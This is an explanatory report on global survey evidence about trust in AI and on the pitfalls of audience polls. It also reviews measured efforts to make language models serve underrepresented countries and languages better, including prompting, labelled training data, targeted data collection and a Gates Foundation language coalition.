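In Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. When Pew surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026, 52% were still more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

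### The first results from Gallup's World Poll

Gallup, working with Microsoft, is asking people in more than 140 countries about AI for its 2026 World Poll. It published results for the first 37 countries in September. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern, but trust varied widely and worry was high in Western countries.

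In 34 of the 37 countries polled, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Among adults who had heard of AI, a majority expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 countries, but a majority expected it to be good for their country in only 18.

The poll defines trust narrowly, as trusting AI "to provide accurate information". In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), a Gallup scientist points out that people may also mean fairness, safety or privacy when they talk about trust. Some respondents felt positive about AI without trusting its information. Daily users tended to trust AI more, but the poll can't show whether use builds trust or trust encourages use.

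The interviewers skip the questions about attitudes if someone has never heard of AI, so the percentages describe only people who have. If 60% of a country's adults have heard of AI and 70% of those trust it, only 42% of all adults have said they trust it. Trust could therefore appear higher in a country where few people have heard of AI than in one where nearly everyone has, even if a smaller share of the first country's adults trust it.

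Gallup also had to make sure that people in different countries understood "AI" to mean the same thing. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Participants generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them, so the final version of the survey names tools familiar in each country. The answers therefore reflect views of products like ChatGPT more than views of, say, face recognition used by the police.

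### Higher trust where measured service is worse

The widest comparison of trust in AI between rich and poorer countries is a survey by the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

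The next table shows these figures alongside measures from earlier sections of how well models serve people. The Claude score is for a model in use around the time of the trust survey, not a current one.

| Measure | Better-served example | Worse-served example |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion match score, DeepSeek-R1 | United States: 0.897 | Egypt: 0.786 |
| Exam score relative to English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | English: 100% | Yoruba: 64.9% |
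| Answers that included something from the country, Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States: 63% | Nigeria: 3% |
| People who trust AI | Advanced economies: 39% | Emerging economies: 57% |

People tend to trust AI more where it serves them worse by these measures, but the pattern is rough. It rests on two group averages, which can't show how closely trust and service are related across individual countries. Some countries outside the rich West also score well on service. Mongolia, for example, was among DeepSeek-R1's best matches.

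Gallup's results cast doubt on any simple link between people's trust in AI and how closely it matches their opinions. The United States, Egypt and Palestine were the only three countries where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones. Yet out of all 66 countries and regions, DeepSeek-R1 matched public opinion best in the United States and worst in Egypt. If people liked AI mainly because it matched their views, Americans and Egyptians should feel very differently about it. However, feelings aren't the same as trust, and the Gallup scientist quoted by Gault suggests that stress in people's lives may affect their reactions to AI.

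High trust in AI may be compatible with low opinion match scores. The scores measure whether a model answers questions about divorce or religion as a country's people do, while Gallup asks whether AI gives accurate information. People can trust a doctor's diagnosis without sharing the doctor's politics. High trust among people whose languages models handle badly is harder to explain, because language performance is more closely related to accuracy.

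### Do people in some countries just say yes more often?

Survey respondents in some countries are more inclined to agree with any statement. This would raise those countries' percentages on questions like those from Ipsos, which ask whether people agree that they trust AI.

But a habit of agreeing can't produce both more trust and less worry, because people who say yes to everything should also say yes to being worried. Gallup asks separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness and worry, and finds especially high worry in Western countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike and colleagues, 2026) reports from a 37-country survey that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries.

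Some people may express more trust and less worry than they feel because they want to please an interviewer. An online sample in a poor country may also leave out much of the population. These problems could make the gap in trust look too large, but the surveys don't show by how much.

### Would people trust AI less if they knew it better?

Most of the evidence is against the idea that people in poorer countries trust AI because they haven't used it enough to see it fail. In Gallup's poll, trust in AI was generally higher among people who used it more. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies reported more AI training and a better understanding of AI than people in advanced economies. But these are people's own estimates of what they know, which can easily be too high.

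The link between use and trust may also be misleading, because people who get bad answers tend to stop using AI. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot in a language it handles badly, 60 give up, and 30 of the remaining 40 trust it. Trust among users is then 75%, but only 30% of the people who tried the chatbot still use and trust it. Cohere warns that when disappointed users leave, developers get even less data from their communities.

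Experience with AI doesn't always build trust. In a 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup found that Americans in every age group had become more familiar with AI and more negative about it. Among adults under 30, 47% said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Inexperience may help explain why some people trust AI, but it doesn't explain well why trust differs between rich and emerging economies.

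### Optimism, or a lack of good alternatives?

BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* reports that people in emerging economies are also more optimistic and excited about AI's benefits. This is consistent with their higher trust in AI but doesn't explain much of it. Optimism could lead people to trust AI, or good experiences with AI could produce both.

A younger population doesn't clearly explain the optimism. In Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), which includes results for all 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely age group to be excited about AI (56%) but also the most likely to be nervous (52%). Young Americans are also growing more pessimistic, which is another reason not to expect a country to trust AI because its people are young.

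The explanation that people trust AI because the alternatives are weak has somewhat better support. People in the Global Dialogues consistently said that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. This suggests that some trust in AI reflects disappointment with the people and institutions it might replace. Such disappointment could also explain the Ipsos result on discrimination, where people rated other humans lower than AI.

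Attitudes in Southeast Asia and the United States are evidence against distrust of institutions being the main cause, though. If it were, trust in AI should be highest where people trust their governments least. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and also the most likely to trust their governments to regulate it. Most Americans have little confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI and are also wary of the technology.

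People may also lack good alternatives to AI because they live hours from the nearest doctor or lawyer or cannot afford one, even if they respect these professions. None of these surveys shows whether such people trust AI more than people with better access do. Comparing people who live near a clinic with people in the same country who live far from one would test this better than comparing countries.

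### Benefits that the tests miss

BusinessWorld reports that Nicole Gillespie, who led the Melbourne study, attributes the higher trust in emerging economies to the greater relative benefits and opportunities AI offers there. Most tests of models can't detect such benefits because they compare speakers of different languages, not how the same people would do with and without AI.

Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of an English speaker's health questions correctly and 75% of a Yoruba speaker's, a gap of 15 points. If the English speaker would have found the right answer 85% of the time without it, and the Yoruba speaker 40%, the chatbot adds 5 points for the English speaker and 35 for the Yoruba speaker. The Yoruba speaker then has more reason to be grateful for the chatbot, even though it is more likely to give them a wrong answer.

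People may also get better service than the tests for their own language suggest. English is widely used in Nigeria and India, and a Nigerian who asks about accounting in English avoids most of the problems that models have with Yoruba. Most participants in Cohere's survey who had another primary language switched to English. Switching helps people who know English well, but surveys of them are a poor guide to how well AI serves everyone else.

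This explanation fits the evidence better than inexperience or a habit of agreeing, though the support for it is still indirect. The surveys record the benefits people expect or report, but don't measure how much AI improved their health, schoolwork or income. Researchers could test the explanation directly by asking people how much they trust AI, recording what they use it for and what they would use instead, and checking the answers AI gave them.

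People can benefit greatly from AI without feeling that it represents them. For example, a shopkeeper in Cairo might rely on a chatbot for letters to suppliers and still be annoyed when it plans his daughter's wedding as if she lived in Chicago. In Cohere's survey, most participants used AI every day, and most also said it had violated their cultural norms. People in Google's 13-country survey considered an inaccurate depiction of a culture more harmful than no depiction.

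## What can a poll of an audience show?

A poll of an audience shows what the people who answered believe and, if the same people vote twice, whether their views changed during a discussion. It can't show what AI training data contains or what the wider public thinks. Audience polls are still worth taking because people in the room can raise problems nobody had thought to test for.

### What 42 votes out of 60 mean

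Suppose a speaker asks a room of 200 people, "Does AI training data reflect the global population?" Sixty of them answer on their phones, and 42 say no. The speaker announces that 70% of the audience think it doesn't.

The vote isn't evidence about the data. The open collections that researchers have examined do fall far short of reflecting the world's population, but they would contain the same text and pictures if 42 people had said yes.

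The figure of 70% may not describe the room either. If the 60 were a random sample of the audience, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.12

The share of the whole audience who would say no would then probably be between 58% and 82%. The margin of error falls from 12 points to about 10 if we account for the 60 being nearly a third of the room. But the 60 chose to answer, and people with strong views about AI may be more likely to do so.

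Without any assumption about the 140 who didn't answer, the possible range is much wider. The share of the audience who think the answer is no could be anywhere from 21% (42 of 200), if all 140 would have said yes, to 91% (182 of 200), if they would all have said no. Both extremes are unlikely, but the 60 answers can't rule them out. The width of this range always equals the share of people who didn't answer, so with 180 answers it would shrink from 70 points to 10.

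Neither range says anything about people outside the room. Even if all 200 answered, the speaker would know only what those 200 think.

### Who comes and who answers

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard where Nate Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience, in which 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters (2023) and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates (2024) agreed with the same statement.

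AI advanced a lot between those surveys, which may explain part of the difference. But people who choose to attend an event about AI possibly killing everyone are probably more worried about it than people who don't. The audience wasn't typical of Harvard students either, since only four of the 89 people in the main analysis were undergraduates.

Those 89 people answered both surveys, before and after the talk. Based on their answers alone, the share of the whole room that agreed beforehand could be anywhere from 46% to 97%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and including their answers would narrow the range.

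### Why a bigger sample isn't always better

In 2003 Britain held GM Nation?, a public debate about genetically modified crops, which received more than 36,000 responses to its open questionnaire. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. But *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared the responses with those of a representative sample of 1,363 people and found that the open responses did not fully represent public opinion.

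Many people in the smaller sample were undecided. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. People without a firm view have little reason to fill in an open questionnaire. According to the Open University, the debate's organisers had set up ten discussion groups partly to check whether the people at their public meetings were typical.

A probability sample deals with self-selection by inviting people chosen at random. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a February survey in which 5,119 of the 5,854 people sampled from its standing panel responded, or 87%. The margin of error was 1.6 points. But the response rate falls to 3% when it includes people who had earlier declined to join the panel or had dropped out.

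The method that gave a range of 21% to 91% for the speaker's audience is almost useless when the response rate is 3%. If 52% of respondents gave a particular answer, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 99%. Pollsters instead assume that, after weighting, the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Random selection doesn't guarantee this, but it makes the assumption far more plausible than it is for an audience, since people can't join the panel just because AI interests them.

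Many international surveys recruit online instead, including the University of Melbourne and KPMG's survey of trust in AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, note that people over 65 were slightly underrepresented in eight of the 47 countries surveyed and that respondents in three were more urban than the population. An online survey also misses people who never go online, even if its respondents match the population by age and sex.

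An average across countries can also change because different countries were surveyed, even if nobody's opinion changed. Stanford HAI notes that the set of countries in Ipsos' AI Monitor, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 2025, has changed over the years. If 30 countries average 50% on a question and the pollster adds two countries at 80%, the average rises to about 52%.

### Seeing how others vote

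A show of hands is the easiest way to poll a room, but people can see how others vote before they answer. Levy, Yardley and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Getting an Honest Answer*, tested how much this matters in 22 groups, mostly students in Harvard classrooms. Half of each group answered with anonymous handheld clickers. The other half then raised their hands, without knowing how the first half had voted.

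Across 61 questions with two possible answers, the half of each group that voted by hand and the half that used clickers differed by an average of 14 percentage points. Chance explains much of that, because the groups averaged only about 50 people, and two random halves of 25 would typically differ by about 10 points anyway. The 54 questions where both halves favoured the same answer give better evidence that people followed the majority. That answer's share was 6.5 points higher among those who raised their hands. Six votes by hand were unanimous, but no clicker votes were.

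The estimated effect was largest on factual questions, at about 12 points, although there were only nine of them. The speaker's question about training data is also factual. When people followed the majority on questions with a right answer, they nearly always moved towards the right answer, so a show of hands can make an audience look better informed than it is.

### Questions that steer or confuse

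The Harvard survey also shows how wording can change what a question measures. Kestin and Soares asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023 without that assumption gave a median answer of 5%.

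The two groups were very different, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the wording. But someone who expects governments to prevent a disaster could answer 5% to one question and 50% to the other without contradicting themselves.

Another problem is that a choice between two answers can't record mixed feelings. While preparing its World Poll questions about AI, Gallup tested one that asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried. Lau and Nugroho report that participants objected to the choice. One Indian woman described herself as "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a South African business owner felt pride, unease and fear, so the final survey asks about each feeling separately. Gallup also split "daily" use into once a day and several times a day, because the two groups felt very differently about AI.

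Some people have no opinion, and a poll should let them say so. Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* describes a debate on the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence". Before the debate, 30% of voters supported the motion, 41% opposed it and 29% were undecided. If the organisers had made everyone choose a side, either side could have come out ahead.

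Leaving undecided people out of the results can mislead just as much. In an American survey that Stanford HAI cites, 41% of people said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. If the unsure people are left out, the 41% becomes 60%, which looks like a clear public demand for stricter rules.

Wording doesn't always change the overall result, though. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys about AI. In one from Pew Research Center, 37% of people chose the middle option, which left few to give a positive answer. But all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones.

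The word "trust" can also mean several things, in both audience polls and large surveys. People who supported the motion might have thought that AI companies were lying, or that they were sincere but too optimistic. Gillespie and colleagues made their questions more specific by randomly assigning each person to one of four subjects: AI that generates content, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Each person read a description of their subject before answering.

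The speaker's question has the same weakness, because "reflect" could mean either proportionality or coverage. Someone who says no, thinking of proportionality, and someone who says yes, thinking of coverage, may both be right.

Trying out a question on a few people can expose such problems, but researchers often skip this step or don't report it. Tahaei and colleagues found no report of testing in 38 of the 44 AI survey papers they reviewed. For their own survey in six countries, they consulted people who knew the countries well and learned that in Japan a question asking for "stories" about AI could suggest either facts or rumours. Testing can't prevent every problem, and they later discarded 12 of the 300 responses because these appeared to be AI-generated or copied from the internet.

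### A small poll about feeling "seen"

RadicalxChange's *Can AI See Me?* (2026) gives unusually detailed counts from an audience poll held in July 2026 at an online side event of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Faith leaders from Britain, Singapore and the United States spoke about their experiences. The organisers then asked what AI governance would need to do "so that everyone here felt seen by AI".

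The 39 participants used Pol.is, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own. They voted on 84 statements during the event and over the next 24 hours.

The setting may have encouraged complaints about AI. In its announcement, RadicalxChange had described AI systems as treating "someone else's assumptions as the default". But only 14 of the 35 people who voted on the statement agreed that AI talks about their faith or culture "like an outsider describing it".

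One participant also challenged the premise of the organisers' question by adding the statement "I don't want to feel seen by AI", and 17 of 33 voters agreed. A survey with fixed questions about how well AI sees people would probably have missed this. Other participants raised concerns that tests of accuracy don't cover. One was sad that a friend spent more time talking to AI than to them, and 17 of 28 voters agreed with that statement. An audience poll is well suited to finding such concerns, which researchers can then investigate in a larger survey.

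Statements with similar percentages of agreement can have different numbers of votes. Of the 33 people who voted on whether communities need a real way to challenge how AI represents their traditions, 97% agreed. Only 24 people voted on whether people need to learn more about being human while they learn about AI, and 96% of them agreed. If we assume nothing about the missing votes, the share of all 39 participants who agreed is between 82% and 97% for the first statement and between 59% and 97% for the second.

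Missing votes are common in this kind of poll. At a conference in Oxford, 61 people used the same software to vote on 20 statements. Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) reports 551 votes, less than half of the 1,220 there would have been if everyone had voted on every statement.

Pol.is also sorts people into groups by how they voted. It placed 13 of RadicalxChange's participants in one group and 22 in another, and left four out of both. The organisers named the smaller group "Boundary Keepers", because they thought it wanted clear limits on AI, and the larger one "Communal Builders", because it supported AI that communities build for themselves. Of the Boundary Keepers, 4 of 13 agreed that communities should be able to build or shape AI around their own values, compared with 18 of 21 Communal Builders.

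The software groups people by how they voted, so the groups' votes should differ. The groups' names may also suggest more than the votes support. Boundary Keepers agreed less often than Communal Builders with 29 of the 31 statements in the published results, including some that call for limits. For example, 69% of Boundary Keepers and all Communal Builders agreed that AI should be designed to prevent emotional over-dependence. Communal Builders may simply have clicked "agree" more readily.

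The organisers interpret the Boundary Keepers' many passes on community-built AI as openness to an idea that nobody has yet demonstrated to them. But some may have passed because they were unsure, uninterested or confused by the statement.

After the event, a working group turned the results into ten principles, and 17 participants voted on them. All 17 supported the principle that communities should build AI, but only 24 of 36 people had agreed with a similar statement in the earlier round. Some people may have changed their minds, or those who liked the idea may have been more likely to stay for the last vote. The published totals don't show which happened.

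### Did the discussion change anyone's mind?

Polling a room before and after a discussion shows a change of opinion only if the same people vote both times. Suppose 60 people vote no and 40 vote yes at the start, and then 20 of the yes voters leave. If everyone who stays votes the same way again, the share voting no rises from 60% to 75%, although the discussion persuaded nobody.

A net change also doesn't show how many people moved in each direction. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of 3 points against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. That could mean 3% of the audience switched to opposing the motion, or that 20% did and 17% switched to supporting it.

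At Harvard, Kestin and Soares avoided both problems by matching each person's two answers. Of the 89 people who answered twice, 29 gave a higher probability of disaster after the event, six gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. A split this lopsided is very unlikely to be due to chance. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The paper also reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose between broad ranges and the median moved up by only one range.

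People who said they had known little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. However, the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and a persuasive talk might have made some people feel that they had known less than they thought.

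The study shows that people's answers changed, but it doesn't show whether the new answers are more accurate or whether the change lasted. Some of the audience may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. Still, many larger surveys can't measure how the same people's answers change. Gillespie and colleagues compared attitudes in 17 countries in 2022 and 2024–25, but they surveyed different people each time, so they could identify general trends but not who had changed their mind.

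### Better questions for the room

The speaker could learn much more by replacing the single question with several narrower ones, which people answer privately:

1. How much have you heard about where AI training data comes from? (Nothing, a little, a lot)
2. In large open collections of captioned photographs, is Africa's share of the pictures larger than its share of the world's people, about the same, or smaller? (Or: don't know)
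3. How well do chatbots work in the language you speak at home? (Very well, fairly well, badly, haven't tried)
4. How well do chatbots take account of people like you? (Very well, fairly well, not very well, not at all, not sure)
5. What, if anything, has a chatbot got wrong about your community?

The second question has a correct answer ("smaller"), so the result would show how much the audience knows about the data. The third and fourth are about things people can judge for themselves, and the fifth lets them describe problems the speaker hasn't thought of. The speaker could repeat the second and fourth after the discussion, using an anonymous code to match each person's answers.

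Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) is a good model for reporting poll results. It states who ran the poll, when, how many people answered, how the pollster recruited them and how it weighted the answers, and it lets readers download the data. It also lists a correction to its documentation, which had stated that nobody claimed to use an AI service that didn't exist. The polling company actually removes anyone who makes that claim.

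Ten of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed didn't report where the researchers found their participants. A useful report of an audience poll would include that, along with the number of people present, the exact question and options, whether people could see each other's votes, and what they had heard beforehand. It can still be short: "About 200 people came to a public lecture on AI. Before it began, we asked them, 'Does AI training data reflect the global population?' Sixty answered privately on their phones. Forty-two said no, 11 said yes and seven said they didn't know."

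## What narrows the gaps?

Better prompts, labelled training data and more examples from small groups have all produced measured gains, most of them modest. Models can also improve on average while becoming worse at reflecting how people differ. Training them on a country's survey answers, for example, made them no better at reflecting the differences among its people. The largest new data project, a coalition of 60 organisations, has a five-year goal but no results yet. The EU's rule on representative data will first apply in December 2027.

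### Naming the country or using its language

The easiest remedy is steering, which means changing a model's answers through the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested it on eight models and ten countries where the World Values Survey used a single language. They asked the survey's questions in English and in the local language, under three conditions. They either didn't mention the country in the prompt, told the model to answer as someone from that country, or added five examples of how people there had answered. Using the local language improved the opinion match score in more than 82% of the 240 comparisons.

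The table gives the average scores of the eight models for two of the countries.

| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Local language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.877 |
| English, country named, with examples | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| Local language, country named, with examples | 0.877 | 0.890 |

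Liu and colleagues conclude that switching language works better than existing methods, but for China and Germany it did no better than naming the country in English. Combining the two methods removed about a quarter of the distance between the models' answers and Chinese opinion. It also narrowed the gap between China and Germany from 0.028 to 0.018, because the improvement was larger for China.

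Averages over eight models hide some large differences. Naming China in an English prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0.835 to 0.895, and switching the prompt to Chinese as well added less than 0.003. Asking GPT-5 in German without naming Germany slightly lowered its match with Germans. Changing only the language produced a statistically significant gain in only seven of the 16 model-country pairs.

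The experiment also left out the people whom models match worst. Its eight languages were Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese, which all have plenty of text online. And because the models stated percentages, they may only have become better at estimating people's opinions.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reports a test of ten models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages. It covered a wider range of countries, including Egypt, Iran, India and Turkey. For each question, the researchers correlated the models' answers with people's answers across countries. On questions from the World Values Survey, the average correlation was 0.23 when only the prompt's language changed, 0.38 when the prompt also named the country, and 0.44 when the prompt named the country but was written in English. The order was the same on questions from a second survey.

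One study found that using the local language helps even when the prompt names the country, and the other found that it hinders. The studies' different measures may explain some of this disagreement. An opinion match score can rise because a model's answers become more spread out, whichever country it is describing, while a correlation rises only if the model gets the differences between countries right. In the second study, changing the language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a country did, but those changes had little to do with actual differences between people in those countries.

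Neither method removed the models' shared tendency to give answers closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Even with the best prompt, the models' answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable varied between the 11 countries about half as much as people's average views did. Their answers on how important politics is in life tended to move in the wrong direction whatever the prompt.

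On this evidence, naming the country is worthwhile when the user has said where they live, since it takes only a few words and usually helps. But the correction is small and depends on the model having already learned something about the country.

### Labelling culture in the training data

If post-training data contains little about culture, developers could train on more cultural material. Sahu and colleagues, who measured that shortage, tried two ways of using the cultural material already in a large instruction dataset. They translated part of the dataset into 66 languages and trained versions of Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model from Cohere.

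The simpler method was to train the finished model further on only the 15% of items with cultural content. Its score on NormAd, a test of what behaviour is acceptable in different countries, rose by only 0.2 percentage points, and its mathematics score fell by 5.

The other method kept all the data and labelled each item with details such as its subject, the country it concerns and its kind of cultural content. The researchers removed the labels from half of the requests but left them at the start of the answers, so the model had to learn to infer them. The table compares the model trained this way with one trained on the same data without labels, and with the finished model that Cohere released. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

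| Test | Without labels | With labels | Cohere's finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (acceptable behaviour) | 65.4 | 73.4 | 70.8 |
| BBQ (avoiding stereotypes) | 41.3 | 47.3 | 67.0 |
| Global MMLU, short version (exam questions) | 44.9 | 47.2 | 53.5 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 55.1 | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| BLEnD (everyday life) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 32.8 |

The 8-point gain on NormAd removed nearly a quarter of the model's errors on that test without making it worse at mathematics. But labels can only help a model use what is already in the data. Labeling a passage as being about Ethiopia adds no new information about Ethiopia, which may be why the score on BLEnD, a test of cultural facts, didn't improve.

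Cohere's finished model was trained on a larger and more carefully chosen mix of data, and it beat the labelled version on everything except NormAd, including by almost 20 points on BBQ. For most of these abilities, the choice of data seems to matter more than the labels. The experiment used one small model, and nobody has shown that labels would help a model the size of Claude or GPT-6 as much.

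### Teaching a model a country's answers

Developers can also train a model directly on a country's survey results. One method, CultureLLM, uses survey questions and paraphrases of them, each paired with an answer based on the country's overall responses. da Silva and colleagues used it to make German and Mexican versions of six open models, then tested them on four subjects that were not in the training material: happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust.

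The Mexican versions' average answers moved 0.038 closer to the Mexican average on a scale from 0 to 1. The German versions' average answers moved 0.087 further from the German average when the researchers sampled full answers. So the method doesn't reliably improve even the average.

It did not improve how well the models captured differences between groups within each country. The overall fidelity score, which combines accuracy with the size and pattern of those differences, fell slightly on average for both countries and rose in only 18 of 48 comparisons for each. The score for the size of the differences dropped from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico and from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany. The models were also no better at predicting which groups of Mexicans disagree with one another.

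A likely reason is that the training gives each question one national answer. A model trained on a single answer for Mexico isn't taught that a retired farmer and a young engineer there say different things. Training on the full spread of answers might avoid this problem. When the researchers tried it on one small model, the model kept more of the differences. They caution that the comparison wasn't controlled, because the training data differed in other ways too.

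A company that tested only the average would have counted the Mexican versions as a success.

### How far extra data goes

Collecting more data from a small group is the most obvious remedy, and the most expensive. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for what it buys:

group's error ≈ A ÷ (examples from the group)^p + B ÷ (all examples)^q + C

The first term shrinks as the group supplies more examples. The second term shrinks as any group supplies more examples, because groups have things in common. C is the error that no amount of data removes. A, B, C, p and q depend on the task and have to be estimated.

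Suppose p is 0.5 and a group that makes up 1% of the population supplies 1,000 of 100,000 examples. If the first term adds 10 percentage points to the group's error, quadrupling its examples to 4,000 would halve that to 5 points, and halving it again would take a total of 16,000. The first few thousand examples from a neglected group therefore reduce its error far more than the next few thousand.

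Helping the small group raises the majority's error only slightly. If the 3,000 new examples replace 3,000 from the other 99% of people, and A is the same for both groups, the majority's first term rises from 1.005 to 1.021 points. The average over the whole population falls from 1.095 to 1.060 points. Under these assumptions, the average is lowest when the group supplies about 4.5% of the data, more than four times its share of the population. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if A, B, C and the exponents are the same for every group, the mix of data that minimises error for the whole population overrepresents minorities.

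A developer who can't collect more data can count each example from the small group more heavily. That often helps, but in the researchers' experiments the dataset's make-up was the most consistent influence on performance. Giving 100 recordings ten times the weight doesn't add new voices, and it magnifies the effect of any odd recordings among them.

The formula fits the results of Ceccon and colleagues. The second term probably matters most for women's incomes, while the first matters most for a language that shares little with others. If the errors come from wrong labels, they are part of C, and the money is better spent on correcting the labels.

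A developer can find out which case applies before paying for a large collection. Rolf and colleagues showed that a small first sample can be enough to estimate the curve and plan the rest. They studied ordinary prediction models rather than chatbots, so their exact numbers won't carry over to a language model, but each new example will probably still help less than the one before.

### A coalition for neglected languages

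On September 21, 2026, a coalition convened by the Gates Foundation set out to close the language gap within five years. It aims to let an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak languages underrepresented in today's models use AI "in their own language and voice" (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026).

The 60 signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI's foundation. African and Indian groups that have worked on these languages for years, such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat, also signed, as did UNICEF, the World Bank, Senegal's digital ministry and the British foreign office. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the most widely used open models, are not on the list.

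The coalition's members promise to build shared language data under open licences, create tests to track progress, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy and consent. They are giving special attention to speech because many people find talking easier than typing. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) describes one existing effort, Project Vaani, in which Google is funding the collection of more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district of India.

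The same report gives the example of a pregnant Malawian woman who says her waters have broken, which a model might translate as her having "thrown away water". A multiple-choice exam in Chichewa would be unlikely to catch that mistake. Anthropic's best model scores almost as well in Yoruba as in English on a translated exam, but the company evidently doesn't take such scores as proof that the problem is solved. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic acknowledged that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

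The coalition's goal is hard to check because a person who gets garbled answers in Hausa is already "able to use" a chatbot in Hausa. The joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a better standard, that AI should work well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them, but it gives no numbers. For each language, the coalition could publish how often speech recognition fails and how often people complete ordinary tasks, next to the same figures for English.

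It is also unclear who will hold the members to their promises. A secretariat will track each member's commitments, but the coalition is still working out its governance. One member, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026), is pressing for more. It calls on developers to test their systems on languages with little data, and on funders to treat language as basic infrastructure rather than something to add after launch.

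Better language data also won't reach people who have no connection. The joint statement acknowledges that electricity, internet access and cheap devices remain obstacles.

### Do local models do better?

Some governments and companies would rather build their own models than wait for American ones to improve. Togo, for example, has asked its citizens for texts, recordings and translations to develop models for the country's languages (Barker, 2026, *Africa's AI challenge*). Supporters see this as a matter of cultural sovereignty as well as accuracy.

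Results so far suggest that a model from a local developer does not necessarily reflect local views. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models matched German opinion better than Chinese opinion. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), cited by Sahu and colleagues, found that models built for India reflected Indian values and customs no better than global models did. A model can learn a language well without learning how its speakers live, and many local models start from a foreign model or are trained on much the same web text as global ones.

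Models designed for many languages also have a mixed record. Cohere's Aya 23, an older model for 23 languages, scored 0.810 against Chinese opinion when Liu and colleagues asked it in Chinese, while GPT-5 scored 0.835 when asked in English. The finished Tiny Aya model got 53.5% on the short version of Global MMLU, while Claude Fable 5.1 got 94.0% on the full version. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of questions can't explain a 40-point gap.

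Small models also have practical advantages. Tiny Aya, with 3.35 billion parameters, is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection or a fee for each question. A clinic with an unreliable connection may get more use from a mediocre model that works offline than from an excellent one it can't reach or afford. A local organisation can also inspect and change such a model, and keep patients' data on its own computers. These are good reasons to fund local models, but a buyer who mainly wants correct answers in Swahili should test the large foreign models as well.

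### Consent, ownership and payment

Collecting more data from small groups means asking more of people who have so far benefited little from AI. Rolf and colleagues note that targeted collection can burden a group with surveillance or bypass its consent. For example, a face recognition company that needs more pictures of darker-skinned women could photograph women who never agreed to it.

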